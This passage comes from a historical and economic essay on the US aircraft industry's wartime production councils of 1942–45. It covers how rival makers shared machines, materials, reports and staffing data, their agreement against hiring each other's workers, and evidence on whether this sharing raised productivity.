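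The story is plausible and fits the procedure the council had described a year earlier. A press of this type usually squeezes the sheet with a thick rubber pad, so it needs a shaped die on only one side, and a truck can carry a set of such dies. The distance was roughly a hundred miles. But the Chamber did not give the date, the number of parts or an estimate of how long Consolidated would otherwise have waited, so we cannot tell whether the night's work prevented a serious delay.

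The companies shared very little know-how that night. Consolidated brought its own tooling, materials and workers, and Douglas supplied only an idle machine. Douglas staff could have examined Consolidated's dies, and Consolidated's crew could have looked around Douglas's press shop. But if the ribs were for the B-24, Douglas would have learned little from the dies, because it had already agreed to assemble that bomber under the earlier pool.

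Much of the emergency help also put little burden on the giver, because the press was idle at night. Neither the council nor the Chamber described a member giving up a machine that its own production line needed that day.

### Metal and wire

Companies also ran short of materials. An aircraft needs thousands of different items, and a plant could have far too much of one size of aluminium tube while it waited for another. A nearby plant might have the opposite problem.

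Government rationing made it harder for companies to exchange metal. At the start of 1943 the materiel committee was helping the War Production Board to introduce the Controlled Materials Plan, a system for dividing up steel, copper and aluminium. The committee drew up a simplified procedure for exchanges between companies, which its members used to help each other through shortages. The council called these transactions exchanges but did not explain how many were loans, swaps or sales.

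The committee also introduced a uniform way to certify the results of physical and chemical tests. Aircraft makers need to know the strength and composition of their metal. If Douglas could accept the certificate on a batch of alloy that North American had bought, it could use the metal without testing it again.

Sometimes nobody had steel bar or tube in the right size. Mills can make it thinner by drawing it through a die, but the aircraft makers were short of firms to do this. The committee found local firms that could take emergency orders.

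About half of the exchanges went to companies outside the council. The council did not identify them, but suppliers and subcontractors seem most likely. A missing part from a subcontractor could hold up an aircraft, so members had a practical reason to help outside firms.

The industry used one transfer of wire as its prime example of sharing materials. According to the Chamber, the Douglas plant at El Segundo was building dive bombers for the Navy when it ran 2,000 feet short of binding braid. This wire connects an aeroplane's metal parts electrically so that static does not become a hazard in a dive. North American sent some from its stock room. The Chamber wrote that Douglas could then deliver dive bombers that played "a key role in the battles of the Coral Sea and the Midway Islands".

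The dates make the last part doubtful as evidence for the council. The companies founded the council in March 1942, the Battle of the Coral Sea began on 4 May and the Battle of Midway began on 4 June. Even if the wire had arrived on 1 March, Douglas and the Navy would have had about nine weeks before the Coral Sea and less than fourteen before Midway. In that time Douglas had to fit the braid and finish and test the aircraft, and the Navy had to accept them, ship them across the Pacific and get them to squadrons that were ready to use them.

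A few aircraft might have arrived in time, particularly for Midway. North American may also have handed over the wire before March, since the two plants were close neighbours and a storekeeper could have arranged it by telephone. If so, rivals were already helping each other without a council. Or the Chamber may have meant only that dive bombers of the same type fought in the two battles, whether or not any of them contained the borrowed wire.

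Whichever it was, the Chamber gave no date for the transfer and no number of aircraft. It was arguing for higher profits, so it had good reason to connect an ordinary stockroom loan with two famous battles. The shortage and the transfer are easy to accept, but the link to the battles needs support from delivery records.

### Training films and staff comparisons

Much process know-how never gets into reports, because it consists of the order in which people do things and the mistakes they have learned to avoid. The training committee tried to pass some of it on to the thousands of new workers the plants were hiring. It built a library of training films, made two of its own, and designed courses to fit companies' hiring plans. It also ran two seminar courses for managers and supervisors.

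The committee offered the films to non-members as well. This was generous, but the films could not have contained many secrets, since the companies were about to show them to every recruit.

The members' staffing figures were more sensitive. The Chamber described surveys that counted the workers at each plant under 21 headings, and the Truman Library lists a "Manpower Utilization Survey" among the national council's papers. The surveyors averaged the size of each department across the companies and charted how far one company was above or below the average. The company in the Chamber's example had more people than average in transport, material conservation and communications, and fewer in plant protection and shipping.

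A manager can use a comparison of this kind to find a company worth asking and departments to check for waste, but it doesn't explain how to run a shipping department. After each survey, the companies received recommendations. The Chamber reported that one plant cut a department by more than a third as a result, but didn't name the plant or the department. A small department isn't always efficient, because the company may have paid an outside firm to do the work or been doing it badly.

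### What the members may have kept back

The industry's accounts contain no list of what the companies refused to share. The Chamber had declared that there would be no secret processes during the war, but in the same document it described the condition that Douglas had placed on its aerodynamic data. The companies must have shared less freely than the declaration implied.

A company could easily hold something back from the index. The cards were supposed to cover all of its reports, and the company itself knew best what reports it had. If an engineer left a result in his notebook, or his manager decided that a study was not yet a finished report, the other members would have had no card to find. The council mentioned no check on whether the lists were complete.

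The armed services could also restrict the release of information. The Information Exchange Division cleared releases of industry information with the Army, the Navy and other agencies, and it checked questions from outside the council with what it called the proper sources. An unannounced military project presumably belonged to the customer as much as to the maker, so a company could not have offered it to seven rivals without the customer's permission.

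None of the ten committees dealt with future designs, bids for contracts or post-war sales. The engineering committee could have handled design questions, and some of the 1,734 reports probably contained design data. But the council chose to describe tests, standards and the work of building aircraft that the services had already ordered. A company could take a full part in this work without revealing its next aircraft.

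The committees' own papers should be a better guide than anything the industry published. The Truman Library holds reports on the Production Division's committees for most months from December 1942 to the end of 1943, and more reports on committee activities up to August 1945. It also has a folder on the national council's operating policies. If a member refused a request, or the companies wrote rules about what they could withhold, these files are the most likely place to find a record of it.

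## From one coast to the whole industry, 1942 to 1945

The Californian council worked partly because its members were close together. Consolidated, for example, could truck its dies to a Douglas press overnight. Martin in Baltimore and Bell in Buffalo were too far from Los Angeles to share equipment this way, and could hardly have done so with each other. But they could still exchange reports, test results and ways of managing a workforce, and in October 1942 they and six other companies formed their own council.

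### The eastern members

The other six founders of the Aircraft War Production Council, East Coast, were Aviation Corporation, Brewster, Curtiss-Wright, Fairchild, Republic and the Eastern Aircraft Division of General Motors. According to their entry in *The Aircraft Year Book*, they wanted to exchange information on every phase of aircraft manufacture with the West Coast council and other industry groups. The companies' presidents formed the board, and seven advisory committees worked under them.

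Eastern's membership is surprising because it was a division of the largest car company, and in 1939 the aircraft makers had tried to keep car companies out of their business. Three years later, Eastern sat on their council as an equal. It was building aeroplanes that Grumman had designed. The Aeronautical Chamber of Commerce's *The Aircraft Year Book for 1945* (1945) lists drawings of Grumman's Avenger and Wildcat under Eastern's name.

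Grumman was not among the founders, and neither was United Aircraft, which owned the engine maker Pratt & Whitney, the propeller maker Hamilton Standard and Chance Vought, which made the Corsair fighter. In March 1943 the council grew from eight members to thirteen by admitting five engine and propeller makers: Wright Aeronautical, Lycoming, Ranger, American Propeller and Curtiss-Wright's propeller division. All five belonged to Curtiss-Wright, Aviation Corporation or Fairchild, which were already represented on the council.

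Chance Vought seems to have joined later. The 1945 volume's index lists it on the same page as Martin, Republic, Fairchild and Eastern, two pages before the national council, but lists nothing in that part of the book for Grumman, Pratt & Whitney or Hamilton Standard. Because an index can miss a name, the missing entries only hint that these companies stayed out. Their reasons are unclear. Grumman was already supplying Eastern with designs and may have felt that it was sharing enough. But United did have ties to the other makers, since its vice-chairman, Eugene Wilson, chaired the industry's trade association in 1944.

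### Joining the coasts

In the spring of 1943 six eastern executives, including Guy Vaughan of Curtiss-Wright, Glenn Martin and Larry Bell, went to California to set up a national council with the Pacific Coast producers. TIME reported that the aim was to cut production red tape for the whole industry. *World War II*, an online history of the industry's war effort, instead describes the council's purpose as sharing technical reports.

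The council probably did both, but its surviving files deal more with government rules and paperwork. The Truman Library dates the by-laws to 13 April 1943 and lists a meeting on materials with the government's Aircraft Production Board on 13 and 14 May. The files also include folders on government questionnaires, price regulations, manufacturers' earnings and cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts. The West Coast council had opened its Washington office in February, so its members already knew the value of having someone there.

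The two coastal councils continued under the national one. The national council's papers include separate "Washington Bulletins" for the East and West Coasts, which presumably carried news from the capital to members, and a folder on a joint East and West meeting at Douglas. It is less clear how a Martin engineer would have obtained a particular Lockheed report. The East Coast's entry describes no equivalent of the West Coast's card index, though its engineering committee exchanged data on metals and alloys and arranged loans of test equipment.

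The makers also shared service work overseas. Each sent service staff abroad to help the forces maintain its aircraft, and the East Coast service committee arranged for them to help with aeroplanes of any make. A Republic man could work on a Curtiss fighter if no Curtiss man was nearby, which must have taught him something about the rival's design, including which parts gave trouble in use.

By then the industry had spread beyond the two coasts, each of which had its own council. The government had put many new plants inland, and the West Coast's share of airframe employment had fallen from 60 to 33 per cent, according to Levenson's bulletin for the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The national council kept a folder labelled "Central Aircraft Council", which may refer to a third regional body or only to a proposal for one.

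### What went to the car makers

The East Coast committees gave the information they gathered to any outsider who asked, according to their entry. The West Coast council regularly exchanged information with the Automotive Council for War Production, the car makers' equivalent. This openness suggests that the committees' findings weren't the members' most valuable secrets.

The aircraft makers also taught car companies directly, and by mid-1944 they resented the terms. The Aeronautical Chamber of Commerce of America complained that its members had "tutored" car makers and other firms in the special problems of building aircraft, engines and parts, and that those firms had kept reasonable profits on this work while its members had not. The complaint served the Chamber's case for higher profits, but it also shows that the companies were keeping track of the know-how they had given away, at least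 to car makers.

### From rivets to housing

Most of the West Coast council's first committees dealt with production, but workers were increasingly the scarcest resource. By 1943 a labour shortage on the West Coast was forcing officials to scale down aircraft production goals, according to TIME's *Manpower*. James Byrnes, who was running the home front for Roosevelt, extended labour controls first used in Buffalo to five West Coast areas, including Los Angeles and San Diego. He also let local officials cancel less essential contracts to free workers for aircraft plants. Neither managers nor unions liked the plan, though few denied that it had worked in Buffalo.

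The national council's correspondence reflects the change. Nineteen folders have titles beginning with "Manpower" and twelve have titles beginning with "Materials". The manpower folders cover absenteeism, child care, housing, incentives, the ten-hour shift, transport, veterans and wage stabilisation, among other subjects. Counting folders is a crude measure, because they may vary greatly in size and the production committees' reports fill several boxes elsewhere in the collection. Still, the companies clearly put a great deal of joint effort into matters that had little to do with how to build an aeroplane.

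Some of the shared know-how was about managing workers. Lockheed had a study called "Labor turnover: its causes and control", and Consolidated-Vultee had charts of absenteeism and a manual for the counsellors who dealt with it. All of this material ended up in the national council's files. A personnel manager at Republic could use it much as an engineer used a report on alloys, at no loss to Lockheed.

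Other work was closer to lobbying. The West Coast council produced a report on the housing that Southern California needed to meet its aircraft schedules. A company asking alone for houses near its own plant would have competed with its neighbours for building materials, but together they could ask for enough houses for everyone. The council also produced a report on transport, with a kit for speakers. The East Coast public relations committee surveyed absenteeism, then took its findings to the Army, the Navy, the War Production Board and other agencies to plan a national campaign against it.

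The same reasoning applied to the draft, which the committees on both coasts handled with Selective Service, the agency that ran it. Losing skilled workers could delay aircraft production, but whenever an aircraft worker was deferred, someone else had to serve in the Army instead.

### Pirating employees

The East Coast industrial relations committee was also responsible for the "elimination of employee pirating", which meant luring away another company's workers, usually with better pay. The entry gives no details. The members may have promised not to hire one another's workers, or only not to approach them, or they may have asked the government to restrain all employers.

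A promise not to hire is the most obvious method, but it differs from sharing know-how. If Martin explains a riveting method to Bell, both companies can use it, whereas if Bell hires Martin's best riveter, Martin loses her. The companies' interests therefore conflict, and a no-hiring agreement settles the conflict to the disadvantage of the riveter, who is not a party to the agreement.

Suppose she earns 95 cents an hour and a neighbouring plant would pay her $1.05. Over a 48-hour week the difference is $4.80, or about $250 a year. If the other plant has promised not to hire her, she loses the raise, and her employer has less reason to match it. Workers who never thought of leaving can lose too, because employers often raise everyone's pay to keep their best people.

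The employers had a reasonable case too. They were training thousands of novices, and a company has less reason to train people it expects to lose to a rival. Moving between jobs also wasted time. TIME had described the same problem in West Coast shipbuilding, where man-hours were lost as workers travelled from yard to yard looking for something better.

The shipyards, however, had dealt with pirating through an agreement between managers and unions under the Office of Production Management. The agreement also covered strikes, and the unions could ask for something in return for their members' lost freedom to change jobs. The East Coast council's board consisted of company presidents, and the council's entry mentions no union on its committee to end pirating.

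Wage controls probably reduced the cost to workers. The National War Labor Board had to approve most pay increases, so a company could not freely outbid its neighbour. The Online Archive of California's *Applications of West Coast Airframe Companies Orders, 1943-1946* lists years of proceedings in which the Californian airframe companies and the unions argued over pay before the board. But a worker could still gain from changing employer by getting a higher job title, a better shift or a shorter journey to work. The East Coast committee was also standardising job titles, which would have made training easier to compare and may have made it harder for a company to attract workers by giving the same job a grander title.

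Airframe workers could probably have earned more by moving to an engine or propeller plant. Levenson's bulletin found that engine and propeller workers were paid more than airframe workers, and from March 1943 the East Coast council included all three kinds of employer. Part of the gap may reflect differences in skill or overtime, so a worker who moved might not have gained all of it. The bulletin also found that workers left airframe plants at a lower rate than they left manufacturing jobs in general, though that rate includes men who were drafted or dismissed and so doesn't measure pirating.

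A ban on hiring from rivals also blocks one of the main ways know-how moves between companies. An experienced foreman knows things that no report contains, and he takes that knowledge with him when he changes employer. But a company that trusted its rivals not to recruit its engineers could more comfortably let those engineers attend joint committees or visit rivals' plants.

The East Coast engineering committee had a way of sharing people that avoided most of these difficulties. Martin needed engineers, and the Otis Elevator Company had some without enough to do. Instead of hiring them, Martin sent its supervisors to Otis's offices in New York to guide them through the work it needed. Martin got the work done, and the engineers kept their jobs at Otis. The committee developed a plan from this experiment for exchanging engineering man-hours, but its entry does not include the number of hours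 exchanged.

### Cutbacks

In March 1944 American factories built more than 9,000 aircraft, the highest monthly total of the war. By that spring they were building more than the forces could use, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, and the government began to reduce production.

In April the trade association's governors, meeting in Los Angeles, called for a national policy on air power that would last into peacetime, according to the Aeronautical Chamber of Commerce's *Air Power*. By about September they were testifying before a Senate subcommittee. Their testimony, which the Chamber published as *The Aircraft Industry Prepares for the Future* (1944), described an industry of 2.1 million workers, of whom about a million worked for 162,366 subcontractors and suppliers. The witnesses recalled that many aircraft companies had failed after the armistice of 1918. They also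 pointed out that car makers would return to customers who had waited years for a new car, whereas aircraft makers could expect demand to fall.

The senators asked what criteria the government should use to decide which companies to cut and by how much. This was an awkward question for an industry that had spent two years presenting itself as a team. A rival's better method did a company no harm while the government wanted every aircraft that anyone could build, but once officials were choosing whose contract to end, it could cause the company to lose a factory, particularly if efficiency was one of the criteria.

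The testimony recommended that Congress make it national policy to advance aviation technology through "competitive private industry". Ten of the association's fifteen governors ran companies that had founded one of the coastal councils, counting Consolidated-Vultee, which was formed from two founders. The recommendation was consistent with their promise to give up competition and secret processes only for the duration of the war, and it shows that they expected to be rivals again.

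No published account describes a council member refusing a request as peace approached. But the committee reports in the Truman Library cover almost every month of 1943, only seven months of 1944 and four of the first eight months of 1945. Members may have met less often, written less down or lost some of the papers, so the gaps do not prove that they were withholding know-how.

### Liquidation

Japan surrendered in August 1945. The Truman Library's list of the national council's records includes vouchers up to December and three folders on its liquidation, but no reason for the closure. The council had been built around war production and had lost most of its work, and another organisation already represented the industry.

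That organisation was the Aeronautical Chamber of Commerce, which had become the Aircraft Industries Association by the time it published *The Aircraft Year Book for 1946* (1946). No document shows that the council formally transferred its duties to the Chamber, but the Chamber was well placed to take over the council's dealings with Washington because many of the same executives ran both. Since at least 1943, the Chamber had also had a department studying post-war problems "not of a competitive nature".

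Some technical cooperation continued. The 1946 volume's index has no entry for the national council, but it lists the National Aircraft Standards Committee, which had worked during the war to reduce the number of materials, sizes and shapes that aircraft makers ordered. The committee belonged to the Chamber and was older than the national council, so it was not the council's successor. The patent pool and the Pacific Aeronautical Library also continued.

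Standards benefit every company that buys aluminium tube, and the patent pool paid inventors a royalty. There is no trace after 1945 of the council's more unusual exchanges, of confidential reports and of machine time at cost. Douglas's offer of aerodynamic data expired when the war ended. If members privately arranged to keep trading reports, the evidence is most likely in the folders on liquidation and on "Reconversion and post war planning".

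## Did the sharing raise output?

The aircraft makers said that cooperation had made them more productive. To support the claim, the Aeronautical Chamber of Commerce of America cited a West Coast council report in its 1944 brief on wartime profits. The report covered direct labour, the work of making and assembling aircraft. A pound of airframe took 1.67 hours of direct labour in January 1943 and 0.87 hours in December, a fall of 48 per cent.

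The Chamber credited the fall to efforts to use workers better. These included the councils' staffing surveys, but also steps that a company could take alone, such as lending idle workers to busy departments. One plant claimed to have saved more than a million hours that way in 1943. Elsewhere, the Chamber wrote that the free exchange of information had brought "vast improvements in manufacturing methods and tooling", but it did not estimate how much of the 48 per cent came from exchange between companies.

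The figure needs checking, because the council was reporting on its own members and the Chamber was using the report to argue for higher profits. The Chamber also claimed that for every 100 workers needed to build an attack bomber in 1940, only nine were needed by mid-1943. That comparison is weak evidence of the council's effect, because the council did not exist for roughly the first two years of that period.

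### The official figures

Government records show that productivity rose a great deal. According to *The Production Record*, the Aircraft Resources Control Office, which managed the aircraft programme, found that an airframe worker produced 1.05 pounds per working day in July 1941 and 2.70 pounds in July 1944. The same chapter lists the hours that seven plants needed for a complete airframe, including subcontracted work, so a plant could not improve its result just by sending work elsewhere.

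| Aircraft | Plant | Hours, January 1943 | Hours, January 1944 | Fall | Council |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-47 fighter | Republic, Farmingdale | 22,200 | 9,100 | 59% | East Coast |
| C-46 transport | Curtiss, Buffalo | 113,000 | 49,500 | 56% | East Coast |
| C-54 transport | Douglas, Santa Monica | 142,100 | 62,600 | 56% | West Coast |
| B-17 bomber | Boeing, Seattle | 35,400 | 18,600 | 47% | Unclear |
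| B-24 bomber | Consolidated Vultee, San Diego | 24,800 | 14,500 | 42% | West Coast |
| P-38 fighter | Lockheed, Burbank | 14,800 | 9,600 | 35% | West Coast |
| B-25 bomber | North American, Inglewood | 14,800 | 10,700 | 28% | West Coast |

We can't tell from these falls how much the councils contributed. By January 1943 every company in the table except Boeing belonged to a coastal council, and Boeing was already sharing the B-17 with two Californian members. To estimate the effect of membership, we would need similar plants that had no council throughout 1943.

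The plants that had been members longest did not improve the most. The Californian companies had belonged for ten months when the comparison began, and the hours they took to build a plane fell by 28 to 56 per cent. The eastern council was only three months old, and the hours at its two plants fell by 56 and 59 per cent. This doesn't show that the eastern council worked better, because Curtiss was taking 113,000 hours to build a C-46 and so had far more to save than North American, which was already building a B-25 in 14,800.

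Levenson published a monthly series of pounds of airframe per employee for the whole industry, including subcontractors' workers. It rose from 21 pounds in January 1941 to 45 in March 1942, when the Californians founded their council. It hardly moved during the council's first year, standing at 46 in July 1942, 45 in December and 43 in February 1943. Then it climbed to 74 in December 1943 and 96 in May 1944.

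The flat year is weak evidence against the council. The industry's workforce more than doubled between March 1942 and February 1943, from 448,300 to just over a million. New workers were slow, and many worked on aircraft that the services would not accept for months. The council's members also employed only part of this workforce.

The industry's claim may overstate the gain, though, because it starts from January 1943. In this series, that was a bad month, with only 38 pounds per employee, less than in any month of 1942. If we start there, as the West Coast council did, the number of workers per pound fell by 49 per cent over the year. If we start a month earlier, it fell by 39 per cent. We don't know whether the Californian plants also had an unusually poor January.

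The West Coast's 48 per cent gain is also almost the same as the national 49 per cent. The comparison is rough, because Levenson counted all employees and the council counted direct hours. But the average working week in airframe plants barely changed during 1943, from 46.3 hours to 45.6, so longer hours do not explain the national gain. The West Coast plants seem to have improved about as fast as plants elsewhere.

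### What experience alone could do

In 1936 T. P. Wright, the director of engineering at Curtiss-Wright, published graphs showing that the cost of an aeroplane fell in a regular way as a factory built more of them. This is the progress curve. In its usual form it is

L = a × N^b

where L is the labour hours for one aircraft, N is the number that the plant has built so far, a is the hours for the first aircraft, and b is a negative number. Every time N doubles, the hours fall by the same percentage.

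Mishina's *Learning by New Experiences* covers Boeing's Plant No. 2 in Seattle, which built almost all of Boeing's B-17s. The first five aircraft of the mass-produced version, delivered in September 1941, took an average of 142,837 direct hours each. In August 1944 an aircraft took 15,316. Fitting the curve to 40 months of data, Mishina estimated b at −0.472, so hours per aircraft fell by 27.9 per cent with each doubling of total output.

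Suppose a plant had built 500 bombers by the start of 1943 and needed 30,000 hours to build the next one. At Boeing's rate of learning, it would need about 21,600 hours per bomber once it had built 1,000, and about 15,600 once it had built 2,000. Building 1,500 bombers during 1943 would therefore cut its hours per bomber by 48 per cent, the same as the industry's figure for the West Coast. A large plant could build that many in a year, since Boeing was delivering 200 B-17s a month by May 1943.

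A plant's own experience could therefore account for the whole claimed fall. But the curve doesn't show which improvements came from the plant itself and which came through the council. If Lockheed copied a better jig from Douglas while building its 800th fighter, its hours would drop, and on a graph the saving would look like the result of Lockheed's own experience.

### Inside the B-17 plant

Mishina was not satisfied with the curve because it fitted badly in 1944. When Boeing began to cut B-17 production, hours per aircraft rose again, reaching 21,357 in December, although total output was still growing. So he looked for what had changed at the plant. His main source was a 1946 Army report that relied on interviews with Boeing staff and included most of the company's corrections, so it may present Boeing's managers too favourably.

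He found little support for the most obvious explanations. Most new equipment was in place early, as Boeing had made 96 per cent of its wartime investment in the plant by the end of 1942. It had designed the plant for 75 bombers a month, and the plant built 362 in March 1944. The bomber did not get simpler either, since most of the 1,549 engineering changes to the three mass-produced versions responded to requests from the battlefield, often for more guns and armour.

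The workers did not become more skilled. Many experienced men enlisted or became supervisors, and Boeing lowered its hiring standards to replace them. The number of women at the plant grew from under 1,000 in 1941 to 16,000 in early 1944. Turnover was high, so most of the people who built the bombers at record speed had worked in a factory for only a year or two.

In Mishina's view, the improvement came from better organisation of the work. Boeing divided the bomber into a growing number of smaller sections, so that more people could work on it at once without getting in one another's way. Better templates and illustrated instructions reduced the number of parts that didn't fit. This mattered because assembly took about 80 per cent of direct hours, and fitters spent much of that time correcting errors. The average time an aircraft spent in the plant fell from 1.48 months in late 1942 to 0.48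 months in 1944.

Much of this depended on people whose hours don't appear in the direct labour figures. The department that planned and controlled production grew from 200 people in 1939 to 2,960 in January 1945, though some of them worked on the B-29. The West Coast council's figure has the same weakness. Part of the saving in direct hours may have come from planners taking over work.

Mishina also tested different measures of experience. The total number of bombers Boeing had built predicted the hours poorly once he included the most it had ever built in a month. He concluded that Boeing learned mainly when it had to raise output to a new high. At each step, its managers had to find out why parts were late and workers were waiting.

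This was process know-how, the kind the council's production committee compared when it discussed tooling and plant layouts. Members could also have helped one another avoid idle time by lending metal and machines. Mishina notes that executives at other heavy-bomber makers were solving similar problems in 1943. They found that some parts travelled more than a mile between work stations fifty feet apart, and that handling took up more than 70 per cent of the time an aircraft spent in production. They straightened the route and kept only eight to ten days' supplies on the floor. The companies may have learned these solutions from each other, or each may have reached them independently after running out of floor space.

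Mishina found that Boeing gave know-how to other companies but did not receive it. Plant No. 2 taught Douglas and Vega to build the B-17, and none of Boeing's earlier work had prepared it for production on this scale. But Mishina was asking whether Boeing had learned by building other aircraft, and he did not trace what its engineers might have read in other companies' reports.

### Lines, buildings and subcontractors

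*The Production Record* credits new production techniques above every other cause of the industry's wartime growth. Between 1940 and 1944 the annual weight of aircraft built grew about 45-fold, while floor space grew perhaps twelvefold and the workforce, counting subcontractors, perhaps sixteenfold. Output per worker must therefore have nearly tripled.

New buildings and machines can raise output per worker as well as total output. *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki, 2023) describes research by Peter Thompson which found that extra capital explained a large part of the productivity growth in wartime shipyards. It probably explains less in aircraft plants. Ilzetzki, an economist at the London School of Economics, found that floor space and hours worked both grew about 2.5 times between January 1942 and the peak, while the number of aircraft grew 3.5 times. Running more shifts doesn't fully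 explain the growth either, because the plants used their capacity most intensively at the end of 1942 and then eased off, just as productivity began to rise quickly.

The best-known new technique was the moving assembly line, on which aircraft pass from one group of workers to the next. It let companies divide the work into simple tasks that new workers could learn quickly. North American started an early one at Dallas in May 1942, and the method spread through the industry in the same years as the councils. The car industry had used such methods for decades and was an obvious source of advice and experienced managers.

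Boeing's record suggests that a plant could improve greatly without copying the car makers. At its Seattle plant, the hours of work needed for each B-17 nearly halved in 1943. Boeing built the bomber's main sections in fixed positions, moved them by overhead crane and used only short lines for final assembly. Ford built the B-24 at Willow Run with a long line and permanent steel dies. Its plant was very efficient once it got going, but it took much longer to start.

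Longer production runs also helped. The Army could not stop changing its designs, so from early 1942 it sent many finished aircraft to modification centres, where workers added the latest equipment. The factories could then keep building a standard model. Some of the labour moved to the centres and no longer counted in the factories' hours, but this probably explains only a small part of the fall, since the centres employed just over 45,000 people at their peak, compared with 936,000 at the airframe plants' peak.

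Subcontracting added factories and workers that the aircraft makers could not have found by themselves. Estimates of its share of airframe production range from a fifth, in Levenson's bulletin, to about 30 per cent, in *The Production Record*. Subcontracting does less to explain the fall in hours per aircraft because, according to Mishina, subcontractors were already doing 28 per cent of the work on the first mass-produced B-17 and never did more than 33 per cent.

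The council may still have contributed alongside these causes. A rival's advice could have helped a company set up a moving line or find a reliable subcontractor faster. But by 1942 the companies' orders already gave them enough reason to look for better methods.

### Orders and productivity

Ilzetzki measured the effect of that pressure using monthly reports that every aircraft maker had to send to the Army, covering 61 plants and 83 models. He found a serious flaw in earlier studies, which had compared a plant's productivity with its total output. The plants that had built the most by May 1945 had already been more productive sixteen months earlier. The services may have given orders to the best plants, in which case high productivity led to high output and the progress curve exaggerates how much plants learned from experience.

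Ilzetzki needed orders that did not depend on how good a plant was. Military reasons, such as the plan to bomb Germany, largely determined how many bombers, fighters or transports the services wanted. So for each plant and model, he predicted demand from the output of all other plants making the same broad type of aircraft. He then compared plants in the same month, after allowing for lasting differences between them.

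When a plant received 1 per cent more orders, its output per hour rose by about a third of 1 per cent within a year, and so did its output relative to labour and floor space combined. In plants that were already using their capacity intensively, the gain in output per hour was about 60 per cent larger, and the gain relative to labour and floor space was about twice as large. The published version of Ilzetzki's *Learning by Necessity* (2024) attributes the gains to better production methods, more outsourcing and less absenteeism.

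The results support a simple account of the industry, in which plants improved because they had to. They do not show whether the councils helped, because the method compares plants in the same month, which removes any gain that all of them made together. If the councils had made every plant 10 per cent more productive in 1943, the comparison would not detect it. Ilzetzki acknowledges that plants may have learned from one another, and says his estimates would then be too low.

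Sharing could also have pushed the estimates the other way. The method assumes that orders at other bomber plants affect a bomber plant only through its own orders. But if bomber makers mostly taught other bomber makers, a plant could become more productive because other bomber plants were busy and had new techniques to pass on. The method would attribute that gain to the plant's own orders.

### Learning from other shipyards

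The most relevant wartime evidence on spillovers, the gains one firm makes from another's experience, comes from shipbuilding. Thornton and Thompson (2001), in *Learning from Experience and Learning from Others*, found that spillovers were a significant source of productivity growth in the yards and may have contributed more than the yards' own experience, though one yard's work helped another only a little. They measured this benefit with a number, theta, which is 0 if a yard learns nothing from a ship built elsewhere and 1 if it learns as much as from one of its own.

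The findings are consistent because the yards built so many ships. If theta were 0.03, a figure chosen only for illustration, a yard that had built 20 ships while other yards had built 1,000 would gain the equivalent of 30 ships' experience from the others. That is more than it would gain from its own work, even though it would learn very little from each outside ship.

The aircraft councils were smaller. If a Californian company had seven fellow members that had each built as much as it had, the same theta would add 21 per cent to its experience. On Boeing's progress curve, 21 per cent more experience means about 9 per cent fewer hours per aircraft. That would have been worthwhile, but it is far less than the 48 per cent the industry reported.

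The council's real effect could have been larger or smaller than the one found among shipyards. Many yards built the same standard cargo ship, whereas most council members built different aircraft, so lessons from one plant may have been harder to use in another. But council members exchanged reports and compared methods on purpose. Know-how could also move between shipyards in other ways, such as when a foreman changed jobs, so the shipyard findings don't measure what a formal council can add.

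### The German aircraft makers

German aircraft makers improved during the war too. In a working paper from the mid-2000s, the economic historians Jonas Scherner and Jochen Streb studied the annual audits of six aircraft firms and found continuous growth, which came from learning by doing and from the firms' expansion. They found no sudden jump under Albert Speer, who became armaments minister in 1942, reorganised production and usually gets the credit for the improvement. The important policy changes had come earlier. The government replaced cost-plus contracts with fixed prices in 1937, and in 1938 it made the firms concentrate on a few types of aircraft.

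The Californian council and Speer both took credit for productivity gains that followed their arrival in 1942, although orders and experience were already pushing productivity up. German industry also had some sharing, since firms built one another's designs and Speer's ministry had its own industrial committees. The comparison therefore can't show how much an American council contributed, only that large gains were possible without one.

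### How to measure the council's effect

The best period for testing the council's effect is March to October 1942, when only the Californians had one. A researcher could compare plants that were building similar aircraft and had reached similar points on their progress curves. If the Californian plants improved faster than the others between March and October, but not before March, the council would be a plausible reason. The monthly reports that Ilzetzki used would supply the hours worked, if enough of them survive from early 1942.

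Even a useful council might have had little effect by October, though, because seven months is a short time and the council exchanged far fewer technical reports a month in 1942 than in early 1943. The comparison would also need to allow for differences in labour supply, since Californian plants were competing with one another for the same workers.

Another test is whether a plant's labor hours per aircraft fell more when fellow council members gained experience than when outsiders did, as they should have if membership mattered. Grumman and the Eastern division of General Motors both built Grumman's designs, and only Eastern appears to have joined the East Coast council. Faster improvement at Eastern would still not prove much, because Eastern was new to aircraft and Grumman was teaching it directly.

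The most convincing evidence would come from individual cases of sharing. If the committee papers record when Douglas received a report on riveting from North American, Douglas's factory records might show whether its riveters then needed fewer hours. Delivery records could show whether a borrowed press or a batch of metal kept a line moving. Each case would account for only a few aircraft, but adding up a few dozen cases would give a better estimate than any industry-wide average. The national council's files, which Ilzetzki has already used for other purposes, are a good place to start.

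## Why the rivals shared

However much the councils added to output, the companies thought the exchange was worth hundreds of committee meetings a year when managers were scarce. In 1939 the larger makers had avoided subcontracting for fear of training a competitor. The war must therefore have made helping a rival less harmful to a company, more beneficial, or both.

The table lists seven conditions for sharing that might explain the change. A condition that already existed in 1939 can't explain by itself why the companies waited until 1942.

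| Condition | In 1939 | In March 1942 |
|---|---|---|
| The government assigned each company its aircraft | No, companies competed for orders | Yes |
| One buyer set schedules and could punish or reward | Partly, since airlines and foreign governments also bought | Yes |
| Pay did not depend on keeping secrets | No | Largely |
| Antitrust cover existed | No | Partly, through official assurances |
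| The companies were close together and met often | Close together, but without a council | Monthly meetings began with the council |
| Most of the useful know-how was process know-how | Yes, but small orders limited its value | Yes, and large orders made it valuable |
| Everyone expected the arrangement to end | There was no arrangement | Yes, with the war |

### Ironmakers and steel mills

Rivals have also shared know-how in peacetime. In 1983 the economic historian Robert Allen described what he called collective invention among the ironmakers of England's Cleveland district between 1850 and 1875. According to Nuvolari's *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution* (2001), these firms spent little on research but told their competitors how they had built their blast furnaces and how well the furnaces worked. Over the period they built taller furnaces and blew hotter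 air into them, which reduced the fuel they needed.

Allen found this behaviour puzzling. If the firms were competing, faster progress would lower the price of iron, so a firm that helped its rivals would reduce its own income. He suggested that the owners might have wanted publicity even if it reduced their profits, that they might not have been able to keep the details secret, or that revealing them might have been profitable under special conditions.

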